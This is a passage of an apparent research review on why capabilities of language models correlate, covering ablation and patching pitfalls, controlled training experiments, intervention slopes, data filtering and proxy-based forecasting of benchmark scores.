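| Rotate and rescale | 91.4% |
| Any linear map | 96.3% |

Random rotations failed. To see why a fitted rotation helps, suppose that going from 52 to 53 changes an activation by (1, 0) in text and by (0, 0.65) in images. Swapping values along the first direction then does nothing in images, but rotating the text change by 90 degrees and multiplying it by 0.65 gives exactly the image change. The actual changes were about 0.65 times as large in images as in text.

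The 91.4% recovery after rotation shows that numbers have the same arrangement in both conditions and that each arrangement controls the answer. It does not measure how much machinery the two conditions share, because after the rotation the researchers made the change along the image condition's own directions. A model with separate components for text and images could pass the same test if both used the same arrangement. The recovery without rotation is closer to a measure of shared directions, and it is only about half.

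### Information that a model may not use

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) trained probes to predict from one model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly, then applied those probes to other models. Average accuracy was 66%. When they removed the directions that the probe relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed. They conclude that models share information about correctness but make little use of it.

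The evidence for both halves of this conclusion is weak. Always guessing the more common outcome would be right 62.9% of the time, so the probes had found little shared information. The 1.5% figure comes from only five problems, the ones that all 14 models in the main group had solved. If every model took all five, that is about one changed answer out of 70. On a larger set of problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% of answers changed.

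Usama and Chang also report no comparison with removing random directions. They removed the information at only one layer, so a later layer might have recovered it. A signal that predicts correctness may reflect how easy the question seems, and such a signal could affect how confident the model sounds without affecting which answer it gives. The study also does not test whether two tasks share a component inside one model.

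### Damage to a common output stage

An ablation can lower accuracy on two tasks because the model expresses its answers to both in the same way. If a researcher damages the units that turn a decision into the letter B, accuracy will fall on every multiple-choice test, including tests of unrelated skills. Testing each ability in several answer formats would help detect this.

Juan and colleagues tested for a similar problem. The model writes a number such as 52 one digit at a time, and nine directions can distinguish the ten possible digits. They therefore split their 22 directions into nine that control the next digit and 13 that have no direct effect on it. The 13 still encoded the number, and with a translation fitted on other numbers, the researchers could match an unseen number across conditions 75.5% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random directions of the same kind and 5% by chance.

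In a further experiment, the researchers swapped only the 13 hidden directions between pairs of numbers such as 52 and 57. The model still wrote 5, but in 77.6% of cases its most likely next digit was the other number's second digit. The researchers interpret this as the model keeping an abstract number in reserve. A simpler explanation is that the hidden directions store the second digit until the model needs it. In that case, the shared structure would still be preparation for output, only one step earlier. Asking the model questions about the number that don't require writing it, such as whether it is even, could help decide between these explanations.

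### Backup components

Ablation can also miss a dependence if other parts of the model compensate for the part removed. Given "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the small language model GPT-2 tends to continue with "Mary". Three attention heads do most of the name-copying, and eight others take over if those three are ablated.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows how easily researchers can overlook these backups. Removing heads one at a time and ranking them by the damage placed a backup above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking heads by how much more they mattered after the three main heads were removed raised this to 94%.

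Suppose two tasks use the same component, but the model has a backup for only one of them. Removing the component would hurt only the other task. This would look like a dissociation, in which one ability changes while a usually correlated one doesn't. Researchers should therefore also remove candidate backups before concluding that two tasks use separate components.

Some apparent repair may instead be reduced opposition between attention heads. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, some heads oppose the main heads even in an undamaged model. Removing the main heads weakens this opposition, so the output falls less than expected. Either way, the drop in output understates how much the removed component normally contributes.

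Backup components also make it hard to compare models. In an initial test on one attention head, *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that fine-tuning increased a model's ability to compensate for the head's removal. Two models could therefore use a component equally but lose different amounts of performance without it.

### From one model to differences between models

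Even a perfect ablation experiment could show only that a model needs the same part for theory of mind and pragmatics. That wouldn't by itself explain why models that score higher on one also tend to score higher on the other (a correlation of 0.68). Similarly, every car needs a fuel pump to accelerate and to climb hills, but if all the pumps are equally good, they don't explain why cars that accelerate well also climb well.

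The shared part can explain the correlation only if models differ in how well it works, and the differences must be large. Suppose scores on both tests have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a model whose shared part is one standard deviation better than average gains 2 points on each. The part then contributes 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, to the correlation. To produce the entire correlation of 0.68 by itself, the same improvement in the part would have to add about 8.2 points on each test. Neither figure depends on whether removing the part lowers scores by 5 points or 50.

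Abilities can also correlate across models even though each model uses separate parts for them. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six large models on 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Removing the 0.1% of neurons most important for one task lowered accuracy by 25.9% on average on other tasks in the same area, but by only 2.5% on tasks in other areas. Yet in Epoch AI's data, the median correlation between benchmarks in different areas was 0.68. If those benchmarks also rely on mostly separate neurons, scale or training data would be a more likely explanation for the correlation than shared neurons.

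The separation may be less complete than it looks. Han and colleagues located neurons with pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. This method assigns no importance to a neuron that behaves identically on both prompts, even if the model couldn't process either one without it. It therefore tends to miss machinery that every task uses. The study also considered only neurons, so tasks in different areas could still share attention heads.

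Measuring the quality of a shared part would require several dozen models from many families, and a measure that doesn't come from the two benchmarks themselves. For theory of mind and pragmatics, it could work like this:

1. In each model, use stories like the one about Anna's keys to locate the part that tracks where people think things are.
2. Confirm by patching that the model uses this part in both kinds of task.
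3. On new stories, measure how accurately the part represents each person's belief, and use this accuracy as the measure of quality.
4. Among models of similar size, date and lineage, check whether quality predicts both benchmark scores.
5. Hold quality fixed and see how much of the correlation remains.

If quality correlated with both scores at 0.8, the correlation of 0.68 would fall to 0.11 in step 5, by the partial correlation formula. If it correlated with them at only 0.4, 0.62 would remain, and something other than quality would have to explain most of the correlation. Noise in the measure of quality would also leave some of the correlation.

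The drop in score after ablation is not a good substitute for this measure, since it depends on whether other units can take over and on how high the model scored beforehand. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no credible difference in this drop between small, medium and large models, although larger models scored higher. Larger models may rely on the located units about as much as smaller ones do, but this doesn't show whether the units work better in larger models.

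Steps 4 and 5 are observational, so an unmeasured feature of the training could affect both the quality of the part and the scores. A more direct test would use two fine-tuned versions of one base model, whose activations are probably similar enough to exchange. If the part represents beliefs more accurately in one version, a researcher could copy that part's activations into the weaker version while both read the same question. If both tasks rely on this part, the weaker version's scores on both should rise more than they would after copying an equally large control part. The researcher would have to copy activations from before the stronger version has computed its answer, because otherwise the copying might transfer the answer itself.

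## Which training experiments would test the causal claim

Experiments on the internals of a trained model can show that two abilities use the same part of it. To test whether improving one ability would improve the other, researchers have to improve the first by training models that differ only in their training data.

In the simplest experiment, a researcher makes several copies of one base model and randomly assigns them to two groups. One group trains on material for ability A, such as mathematics problems. The other, the control group, trains for equally many tokens on something unrelated, such as history questions. The researcher then tests every copy on both A and B. The copies started out identical, so size, release date and lineage can't explain a difference between the groups.

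Other designs change the direction of training, the stage at which it happens or the method:

| Design | Control arm | What the control rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Train on A, measure B | Equal tokens of unrelated data in the same format | Effects of further training in general |
| Train on B, measure A | The same | The same effects, so that the two directions can be compared |
| Remove A's data before pretraining | Remove equal tokens of unrelated data, and refill both gaps with the same neutral text | Effects of losing text of any kind |
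| Vary the shares of A's and B's data at fixed compute | Little of either, topped up with neutral text | Extra compute, and one kind of data crowding out the other |
| Raise A by two different routes | Unrelated data by each route | Side effects of the training method |
| Repeat any of these over random seeds | Equally many control runs | Luck |

Many studies have no control arm and compare the trained model only with the original base model, which mixes the effect of the mathematics with the effect of any further training. A base model has only learned to continue text. After training on almost any set of questions and answers, it may give shorter answers and put them where the scoring program looks, and its score on B may rise for that reason alone.

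In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and gets a reward for good ones. The control arm could instead reward answers at random. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) cites evidence that even spurious rewards can bring out better mathematical reasoning.

### The intervention slope

A useful summary of such an experiment is the change in B for each point of change in A:

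intervention slope = (B after training on A − B in the control arm) / (A after training on A − A in the control arm)

The intervention slope is the change in B divided by the change in A, both measured against the control arm. We can compare it with the slope across released models, which is the correlation times the standard deviation of B divided by that of A. Suppose the slope across models is 0.8, so a model that scores 10 points higher on A typically scores 8 points higher on B. If training raises A by 10 points and B by 1 compared with the control arm, the intervention slope is 0.1, an eighth of the slope across models. Raising A this way therefore raises B much less than the slope across models would suggest, although another way of raising A might raise B more.

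The slope equals the effect of A on B only if the training affects B entirely through A, not also through a shared representation. Otherwise, a developer can still use the slope to predict how much B will change when this training raises A. The slope becomes unreliable when the training barely raises A, because calculating it then means dividing by a number close to zero.

### How many runs are needed

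Two training runs with the same data but different random seeds give different scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *δ* at the usual 5% threshold, when scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation *σ*, each arm needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

runs. For a 2-point effect and a seed standard deviation of 1 point, this gives 2 × 7.84 / 4, or 3.9, so about four runs per arm. A 1-point effect would need about 16.

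The normal approximation overstates power for such small samples. If the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation from the same eight runs, the chance of detecting the 2-point effect is about 65%, and raising it above 80% takes six runs per arm. Four runs per arm would still be enough for the example above, because the interval around the slope of 0.1 would run from about −0.1 to 0.3, far below 0.8.

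The repeats have to be separate training runs, because testing one trained model several times doesn't show how much training varies. In *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models of different designs on a task that requires both exact recall and step-by-step tracking, with success criteria fixed in advance. Only a hybrid design succeeded on every seed. But one run of a purely recurrent design also solved the task, so a comparison with one run per design might have shown no difference. Chen and colleagues therefore claim only that the hybrid learns the task more reliably.

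### Raising mathematics by two routes

The most thorough experiments on transfer between abilities concern mathematics. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first tested more than 20 released models. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved in other areas, although those trained by reinforcement learning usually had. Because the models also differed in many other ways, the researchers then trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers, and another by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate correct solutions written by the larger model Qwen3-32B.

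Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with problems from the same collection and added a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B. The table shows changes from the base model, in points, averaged over each study's mathematics and coding tests. The science test is GPQA Diamond.

| Study and model | Route | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Coding slope |
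|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues, Qwen | Reinforcement | +26.2 | +10.9 | +15.1 | 0.42 |
| Huan and colleagues, Qwen | Supervised | +22.1 | −7.8 | +13.3 | −0.35 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen | Reinforcement | +12.1 | +2.8 | +4.9 | 0.23 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen | Supervised | +26.4 | −9.4 | +13.7 | −0.36 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Gemma | Reinforcement | +2.2 | +0.4 | −2.2 | unreliable |
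| Cheng and colleagues, Gemma | Supervised | +2.4 | −16.1 | −5.3 | unreliable |

The two routes give Qwen coding slopes with opposite signs. If better mathematics by itself made a model better at coding, the slopes should be about the same. A rise in the mathematics score therefore doesn't determine what happens to coding, and a developer who used mathematics as a proxy for coding would have been badly wrong about the supervised models.

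On the science test, the two routes give much closer results, with slopes of 0.58 and 0.60 in Huan and colleagues' experiment. Science questions may depend on mathematics, or the model may have learned from both routes to reason at length before answering, which would help with either subject. Training a control arm on equally long non-mathematical reasoning could separate these explanations.

A control arm could also change how we interpret the coding results. Suppose that training a model to imitate Qwen3-32B's answers to history questions had lowered coding by 17 points and left mathematics unchanged. Compared with that control, training on the mathematics solutions would have raised coding by 9.2 points, and the slope would be 0.42, the same as for reinforcement learning. This would mean that imitation harmed coding while the mathematics improved it. Both studies compare with the base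 model, so they can't rule this out.

The reinforcement learning slopes, 0.23 and 0.42, are still substantial. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different areas, which would be a slope of about 0.7 if the scores on both benchmarks were equally spread out. The reinforcement learning slopes are a third to three fifths of that. The comparison is rough because Epoch used other tests and models, and each figure in the table comes from a single trained model.

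The Qwen results may not generalise to other models. Training on the same problems barely improved Gemma's mathematics, perhaps because Google had already trained it to follow instructions and solve problems, whereas the Qwen model was a base model. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the heavy losses after supervised training also occurred because solutions by a large Qwen model suit a small Qwen model better than they suit Gemma.

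### What fine-tuning changes besides the ability

Fine-tuning a model to improve one capability also changes the length and format of its answers and how well it follows instructions, and each of these affects its scores on many tests.

In one example from Huan and colleagues, a user asks for an email telling their boss that they are quitting. The reinforcement-trained model's reply contained 14 words or word fragments that the base model would have ranked differently, compared with 158 in a supervised model's reply. The supervised model had begun to insert words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" from its mathematics training. On IFEval, an instruction-following test, the supervised model that wrote out its reasoning fell from 69.2% to 42.3%.

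Some published score changes are too large to be changes in ability. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen's score from 11.8 to 53.6 on CoQA, a test in which the model answers conversational questions about a passage. Supervised training on mathematics instead lowered the score to 1.6. CoQA rewards word overlap with a short reference answer, so a model that writes too much scores badly even if it understood the passage.

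Both supervised models also scored exactly 0.0 on HaluEval, where the model has to say whether an answer contains invented material. Guessing yes or no would be right about half the time, so the scoring program probably failed to extract their answers. They also scored 0.0 on a science test that allowed only 4,096 tokens, and they may have reached that limit before they finished reasoning.

How researchers test the base model matters just as much. Huan and colleagues summarise their results with a Transferability Index, which is the average percentage gain on other tests divided by the average percentage gain on mathematics. For the model trained with reinforcement learning, they report an index of 79.6 on other reasoning tasks, though the published scores give about 84. Most of this comes from ACPBench, a planning test on which the base model scored 10.7 and the trained model 65.4. Cheng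 and colleagues measured the same base model at 54.3 on ACPBench. With that base score, the index would have been about 14.

The index also has the small-denominator problem. A second supervised model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, gained only 4.6 points in mathematics but rose from 10.7 to 69.3 on ACPBench, which gave it an index of 741.5.

Researchers can reduce these problems by allowing enough tokens for long reasoning and by using remedies from earlier sections, such as varying the answer format and preparing every model equally for the tests. They still need a control arm to detect side effects they didn't anticipate.

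A real rise in a mathematics score can come from learning new methods or from using known ones more reliably. After reinforcement learning, Qwen solved 33.5% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition on a single attempt, up from 15.7%. But given 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 83.3% at least once, down from 90.0%. Most of the improvement on single attempts therefore seems to come from more reliable use of known methods.

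Cheng and colleagues compared the methods the model used before and after mathematics training on 240 mathematics, science and coding questions, with 16 answers to each. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, eight of the base model's answers used binary search, and all 16 did after the training.

They explain transfer with a simple model in which the language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. With a single training question, the probability of a strategy on a new question is proportional to

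old probability × (probability on the training question after training / before training)^*c*

where *c* measures how much the model's representations of the two questions overlap. Suppose training raises a strategy from 20% to 80% on the training question, the strategy also starts at 20% on the new question, and *c* is 0.5. The strategy's weight becomes 0.2 × √4, or 0.4. The weight of all other strategies becomes 0.8 × √0.25, also 0.4. The strategy's probability on the new question is therefore 50%.

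The model improves if that strategy is right for the new question and gets worse if the question needs a different one. Two tasks can therefore share a representation and still show negative transfer, so a drop in B is not evidence that they have nothing in common.

### Training in both directions

If capability B depends on capability A but A doesn't depend on B, training on A should help B more than training on B helps A. Several studies have trained models on one subject at a time and found such asymmetries.

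*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved puzzle solving but often reduced coding performance. Training on code generally helped a model that already followed instructions, but it caused another formatting problem in a base model, whose answers became so rigid that the scoring program often couldn't extract them on other tests.

*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that models reached about 97% on a logic test only after training on logic. Puzzle training helped moderately, while training on mathematics or science helped much less, with scores mostly levelling off at around 30%. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning*, mathematics, coding and science gained from training on other subjects, whereas logic, simulation and table questions improved mainly with their own training data.

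In these results, training on logic or puzzles improves mathematics, but training on mathematics does not improve logic or puzzles. Both papers suggest that this asymmetry arises because pretraining contains less material like the logic tasks, rather than because the causal effect runs only one way. A model that has seen a lot of mathematics may need only a little reinforcement of any kind to bring that ability out, but it may have seen far fewer logic puzzles. Each direction therefore needs its own control arm, in which the model is trained on something unrelated. If unrelated training improves mathematics as much as logic training does, the gain is not specific to logic training.

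*REASONING GYM* (2025) shows why such a control is needed. Models trained on games improved on algebra by 21.8%, although they did poorly on the games. If their play barely improved, better play is unlikely to have caused the algebra gain. The models first learned to use the right format, which earned a bonus in the reward, and this might have helped with algebra too.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, come closer to ruling out format as the explanation. They trained models on artificial logic problems with made-up words, where the model must choose the one conclusion that follows from a list of facts and rules. The simplest of the five versions used only "if-then" rules, and the others added "and", "not", "or" and "for all" in turn. Training on the version with all of these raised the average score on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks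 by up to 10.66 points.

All five versions had the same multiple-choice format and the same kind of reward, but the simpler ones gave smaller gains that levelled off early. The simpler versions are controls for the fullest one, so format can't explain the difference between them. Leaked test questions can't explain it either, because a program generated the problems. But the fuller versions are also harder and may have taught the models to reason for longer, so the content of the logic is not the only possible cause.

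The order of training can also matter. In *When Domains Interact*, models trained on mathematics and then science scored 2.5 points higher in science than models trained only on science. Training other models on unrelated material before science would show whether the gain came from the mathematics or just from the additional training.

### Removing data

Researchers can also lower A by removing material about A from the training data. If A falls and B stays the same, B doesn't depend on A or on anything else the model learns only from that material. This method avoids the side effects of fine-tuning, but a filter that removes hacking guides will also remove some ordinary discussion of software. Removing the same number of tokens of unrelated text from a control model's data would show the effect of having less text, and removing similar but harmless text from a second control's data would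 show the effect of an imprecise filter.

Most of this research is about safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that some training data is disproportionately responsible for dangerous capabilities, as virology papers are for a model's ability to help with harmful biology. It lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality as obstacles to removing such data.

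*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on filtered data. The suppressed capabilities stayed low through up to 10,000 steps (305 million tokens) of further training meant to restore them. This suggests that the models lacked the knowledge, because a short course of training would probably have restored it if they had only stopped showing it.

Scores on other tests matter more for explaining why capabilities correlate. If a model lost its dangerous knowledge of biology but still did well in ordinary biology and chemistry, this would show that the dangerous knowledge can vary separately, but it would not explain why the two kinds of knowledge usually go together.

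Filters can also miss relevant data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that early language models sometimes acquired knowledge that seemed absent from their training data. If A barely falls after filtering, the experiment provides little evidence about A's effect on B.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone would be able to download, and said it had removed cyberattack material from the training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) adds that Moonshot removed the material from a middle stage of training and from reinforcement learning, but kept general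 coding tasks.

The gap is larger than it looks because a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The share of unsolved tasks doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%.

Moonshot's release is weak evidence about how hacking relates to other skills. The published comparison is one score on one in-house test. Moonshot did not publish the unfiltered version's scores on ordinary coding, so outsiders can't tell whether coding fell along with hacking. There is also no control model trained with the same number of tokens of unrelated material removed, so some of the drop could come from training on less data or fewer tasks. Each score seems to come from a single training run, so a few points of the difference could be due to chance.

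The older Kimi K3 scored 33.3% on the same test, so the hacking score rose by almost 48 points even with the material removed. General coding ability may carry over to hacking. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training across hundreds of domains, and any of them could have contributed. K3 had also finished its original pretraining before the material was removed, so it may already have learned a good deal about attacks.

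### Varying the training mixture

A factorial experiment varies two kinds of data at once. Suppose every run trains on 100 billion tokens. Mathematics makes up 2% or 10% of them, code makes up 2% or 10%, and ordinary web text fills the rest. Here are invented coding scores for the four combinations:

| | Little code | More code |
|---|---|---|
| Little mathematics | 30 | 42 |
| More mathematics | 33 | 45 |

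The additional mathematics data raises the coding score by 3 points with either amount of code. If the last score were 50 instead of 45, mathematics would add 3 points with less code and 8 with more. That would suggest that the two kinds of data help each other, as in the mutualism model of section 2.

The total amount of training data has to stay fixed, because otherwise the runs with more data would also use more compute. Any change in the amount of mathematics or code has to be offset by a change in web text. If more mathematics meant less code, a fall in coding performance could look like a conflict between the skills when it only reflected less training on code. The design also needs fewer runs than separate experiments on mathematics and code, because every run is used in both comparisons. Four runs in each of the four cells give eight runs with more mathematics and eight with less,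 and the same 16 runs can be regrouped to measure the effect of code.

Cheng and colleagues ran two of the four cells. They trained Qwen on 48,000 mathematics problems alone, and on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems, for the same number of steps. With the coding problems, the coding average was 2.7 points higher and the mathematics average was 6.9 points higher. The mathematics gain could be transfer from coding, which would be a large effect for a small addition, but with one run per cell it could also be chance. The two missing cells, training on code alone and training for equally long on neither, would show whether code raises the mathematics average without the mathematics problems.

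Suites of controlled pretraining runs already offer something similar. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses one called DataDecide, which contains small models trained on 25 different collections of text at 14 sizes. Correlating two tests across the 25 collections at a single size shows how far data alone makes the scores move together, because neither differences in scale nor descent from different base models can produce that correlation. It doesn't isolate the effect of A's data, because a collection with more mathematics usually differs in other ways too.

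### What each explanation predicts

The next table gives the expected results, relative to the control arm, if a single explanation accounted for the whole correlation between A and B.

| Explanation | Train on A | Train on B | Remove A's data | Vary both shares | Raise A by two routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | B stays level | A stays level | Only A falls | Each kind of data moves its own test | B stays level both times |
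| Task exposure | B rises if the material resembles B's test | A rises if the material resembles A's test | B falls if the removed text resembled its test | Data moves the tests it resembles | B rises only by routes that resemble its test |
| Shared representation | B moves if the shared part changes | A moves if the shared part changes | Both fall, unless other text builds the shared part | Either kind of data can move both tests | B's change per point of A depends on the route |
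| B depends directly on A | B rises | A need not rise | Both fall | A's data moves both tests, B's data mainly B | B rises equally per point of A |

No single column separates all four explanations. Training on A can raise B under three of them, so a positive result is mainly evidence that scale isn't the only explanation. Training models of two sizes on the same data would test scale directly. Task exposure is best tested by changing the format and wording of B's test, since an improvement that comes only from practice with a format should then disappear.

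A shared representation and direct dependence of B on A are the hardest explanations to tell apart. Training each capability and measuring the other helps, but B's tasks may give practice in A. For example, physics problems involve algebra, so training on them could improve algebra even if physics depends on algebra and not the reverse. Improving A by two different methods is more informative. If B depends directly on A, both methods must produce the same gain in B per unit of gain in A, once controls have removed each method's side effects.

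Correlations between capabilities probably have several causes, so the sizes of the effects matter more than whether they exist. If the slope is 0.3 under intervention and 0.8 across models, both transfer and scale could contribute to the correlation.

### Cost, and whether small models are a guide to large ones

These experiments take a lot of compute because each arm must be run several times. One of Cheng and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs took 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 answers per problem, or about 1.6 million answers. Two arms with six runs of that size each would need nearly 20 million answers.

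Pretraining experiments are practical only with small models. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A factorial experiment with 16 such runs takes 1.9 × 10²¹. Training a single model with 14 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens would take 13 times as many operations as all 16 runs combined.

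Small models may not behave like large ones. A model too weak to write a working program will score near zero on coding in every arm of the experiment, which will then show no transfer even if a larger model would. A shared representation might also form only above a certain size. Patel and colleagues cite research showing that only a minority of scaling laws for specific tasks extrapolate reliably.

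Their own results are more encouraging. They used models with 4 million to 90 million parameters to predict which of DataDecide's 25 training data collections would be best for a model with one billion. They measured how well the small models predicted each next word in expert solutions, rather than asking them to solve the problems. This predicted the best collection as accurately as ordinary testing, with about a ten-thousandth of the compute. A small model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign the right next step a higher probability than a weaker model does.

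The same measurement could reveal transfer in models too small to pass B's test. But a model trained on solutions in the expert's style will predict the expert's words better on any subject, so the control arm would have to train on text in that style too. Ranking collections of text is also easier than estimating an intervention slope, since a ranking can be right even if all the effects are much larger or smaller in the target model.

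Running the experiment at several model sizes would show whether the slope is stable. If it were 0.1 at 100 million parameters, 0.2 at one billion and 0.3 at ten billion, a developer could not safely assume that it would stay at 0.3 for a model a hundred times larger. A slope of about 0.2 at all three sizes would let the developer predict 0.2 for a larger model and check it with a few fine-tuning runs, which take far less compute than pretraining. The difference between Qwen and Gemma, which are nearly the same size, suggests that those checks should also cover several model families.

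## When a proxy can be used without knowing its cause

Many people who use a proxy don't need a training experiment. A developer choosing between two finished models only needs to know which will do better on the target, so any relation between proxy and target that holds for those two models is enough. Similarly, a sailor can use a falling barometer to forecast a storm without knowing why it falls, even though moving the needle by hand wouldn't cause a storm.

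A proxy can be used for forecasting only if its relation to the target is stable, meaning that at each proxy score, new models have the same chance of a given target score as old ones did. This can be true even if neither ability affects the other. In section 1's example, where a fifth of models come from a strong base model, models that pass A pass B 65% of the time. A forecaster can rely on the 65% as long as that share stays the same. If half of new models come from the strong base, the figure rises to 82%, and if only one in twenty does, it falls to 36%. If passing A itself gave a model a 65% chance of passing B, and nothing else connected the two, the figure would stay at 65% whatever the share. Forecasters who don't know the cause therefore have to keep checking the relation, because they can't tell which changes will break it.

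### Forecasts that work without a mechanism

The best evidence that proxies can be used purely for prediction comes from the expert-solution proxies of Patel and colleagues (section 8). They combine ten statistics, such as the rank of the expert's next word fragment among the model's guesses, with eight ways of weighting the fragments, which gives 80 proxies from one reading of a solution.

For choosing training data, the best proxy was how often the expert's fragment was among the model's top five guesses, with more weight on common fragments. Small models trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute correctly ordered more than 85% of the 300 possible pairs of 25 text collections. Guessing would get half right on average.

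The researchers apparently picked this proxy after seeing how all 80 did on the same collections, so the 85% is probably a little too high. Another of their experiments, on ranking 18 reasoning models, suggests how much this kind of choice can matter. When they chose the best single proxy using every result, its average rank correlation with benchmark scores was 0.62, compared with 0.54 when they chose the proxy on four benchmarks and tested it on two others.

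A weighted combination of all 80 proxies did much better, averaging 0.81 on benchmarks left out of the fitting, compared with only 0.36 for the models' ability to predict ordinary web text. However, the 18 models in the test included the ones used for fitting, so the result is stronger evidence that the combination works on new benchmarks than that it works on new models.

Patel and colleagues also forecast accuracy within one training run of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps and predicted accuracy on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points with their proxies, 5.9 with ordinary prediction loss and 5.5 with compute alone. But the proxies gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, and on one of the others they were off by 6.9 points while the compute curve was almost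 exactly right. The comparison also seems to use the proxy's actual value at the end of training, which a developer would have to forecast too. In a separate test, the researchers extrapolated the proxies to about four times the compute, with an average error of 3% of the proxies' range.

None of this required knowing why the proxies work. Patel and colleagues suggest an explanation, but a developer could use the rankings even if it were wrong.

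### New recipes and new kinds of model

In the corpus experiment, the large models all trained with the same settings. Developers usually tune the settings to the data, and this can change which data is best. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 collections of text and tuned the larger models separately for each. When the small models trained with a standard learning rate, which sets how far a model's parameters move at each step, their ranking of the collections had a correlation below 0.75 with the tuned larger models' ranking. In one case, a slightly higher learning rate reversed the ranking of two versions of the same collection.

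They explain the reversals with a single training step. If the learning rate is *η*, the step reduces the loss on the test text by about

*aη* − *bη*²

Here *a* measures how well the step's direction suits the test text, and *b* measures how sharply the loss curves along that direction. Suppose *a* is 3 and *b* is 4 for one collection, while *a* is 2 and *b* is 1 for another. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first collection is better (0.26 against 0.19). At 0.5, the second is better (0.75 against 0.5). When the learning rate is very small, the second term, which contains *b*, is negligible. Using such rates raised the correlation above 0.92 for all three types of small model tested, so a partial explanation of the failure helped the researchers repair the proxy.

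Wang and colleagues' largest models had only about a billion parameters, but their results suggest that a developer who tunes the settings for each collection may get fewer than 85% of pairs right with Patel and colleagues' proxy.

A proxy fitted to old models can also fail on new ones. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, tested ways of estimating a model's full benchmark score from a few of the questions. Some methods learn from earlier models' answers which questions to use or how to weight them. These methods did worse than a random sample of questions on model families left out of the fitting, on later models, and on models stronger or weaker than those used for fitting. Most had done no better than random sampling even on familiar kinds of model, so the change of models explains only part of this. The effect of the change is clearest for ZipBench, which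 beat random sampling on average before the change but did worse afterwards (an average error of 2.2 points against 2.0).

A random sample of a benchmark's questions can serve as a proxy for the full benchmark without relying on a relationship learned from other models. If a model answers half of 1,000 questions correctly, an estimate of its score from 200 of them drawn at random has a standard error of 3.2 points, regardless of who developed the model or how it was trained.

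### Laboratories with different slopes

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, examined how well coding scores predict science scores across 34 leading models from ten laboratories. The coding test was SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix problems in real software, and the science test was GPQA Diamond. The scores correlated at 0.72. The best line was

science score = 46.4 + 0.513 × coding score

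with a 95% prediction interval of 16.2 points either side. A coding score of 80 therefore predicts a science score of 87, but the interval runs from 71 to beyond the maximum of 100.

Separate lines for each laboratory have very different slopes. Amin reports the highest and lowest, and the published scores give the two in between:

| Laboratory | Entries | Range of coding scores | Science points per coding point |
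|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 60 to 81 | 1.15 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 41 to 81 | 0.97 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 33 to 80 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 17 to 74 | 0.23 |

The fivefold difference between Google's slope and DeepSeek's is estimated from nine models. Removing Gemini 2.0 Flash lowers Google's slope to 0.57. Adding DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out after Amin had finalized the dataset, raises DeepSeek's to 0.32. The 95% confidence intervals also overlap, at about 0.05 to 2.3 for Google and −0.05 to 0.5 for DeepSeek. The laboratories may well differ, but these data can't show by how much.

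Amin calls the method descriptive rather than causal, but also writes that Google "converts each SWE point into 1.15 GPQA points". Nobody raised a model's coding score to see what happened to its science score, so this slope doesn't measure the effect of raising one on the other.

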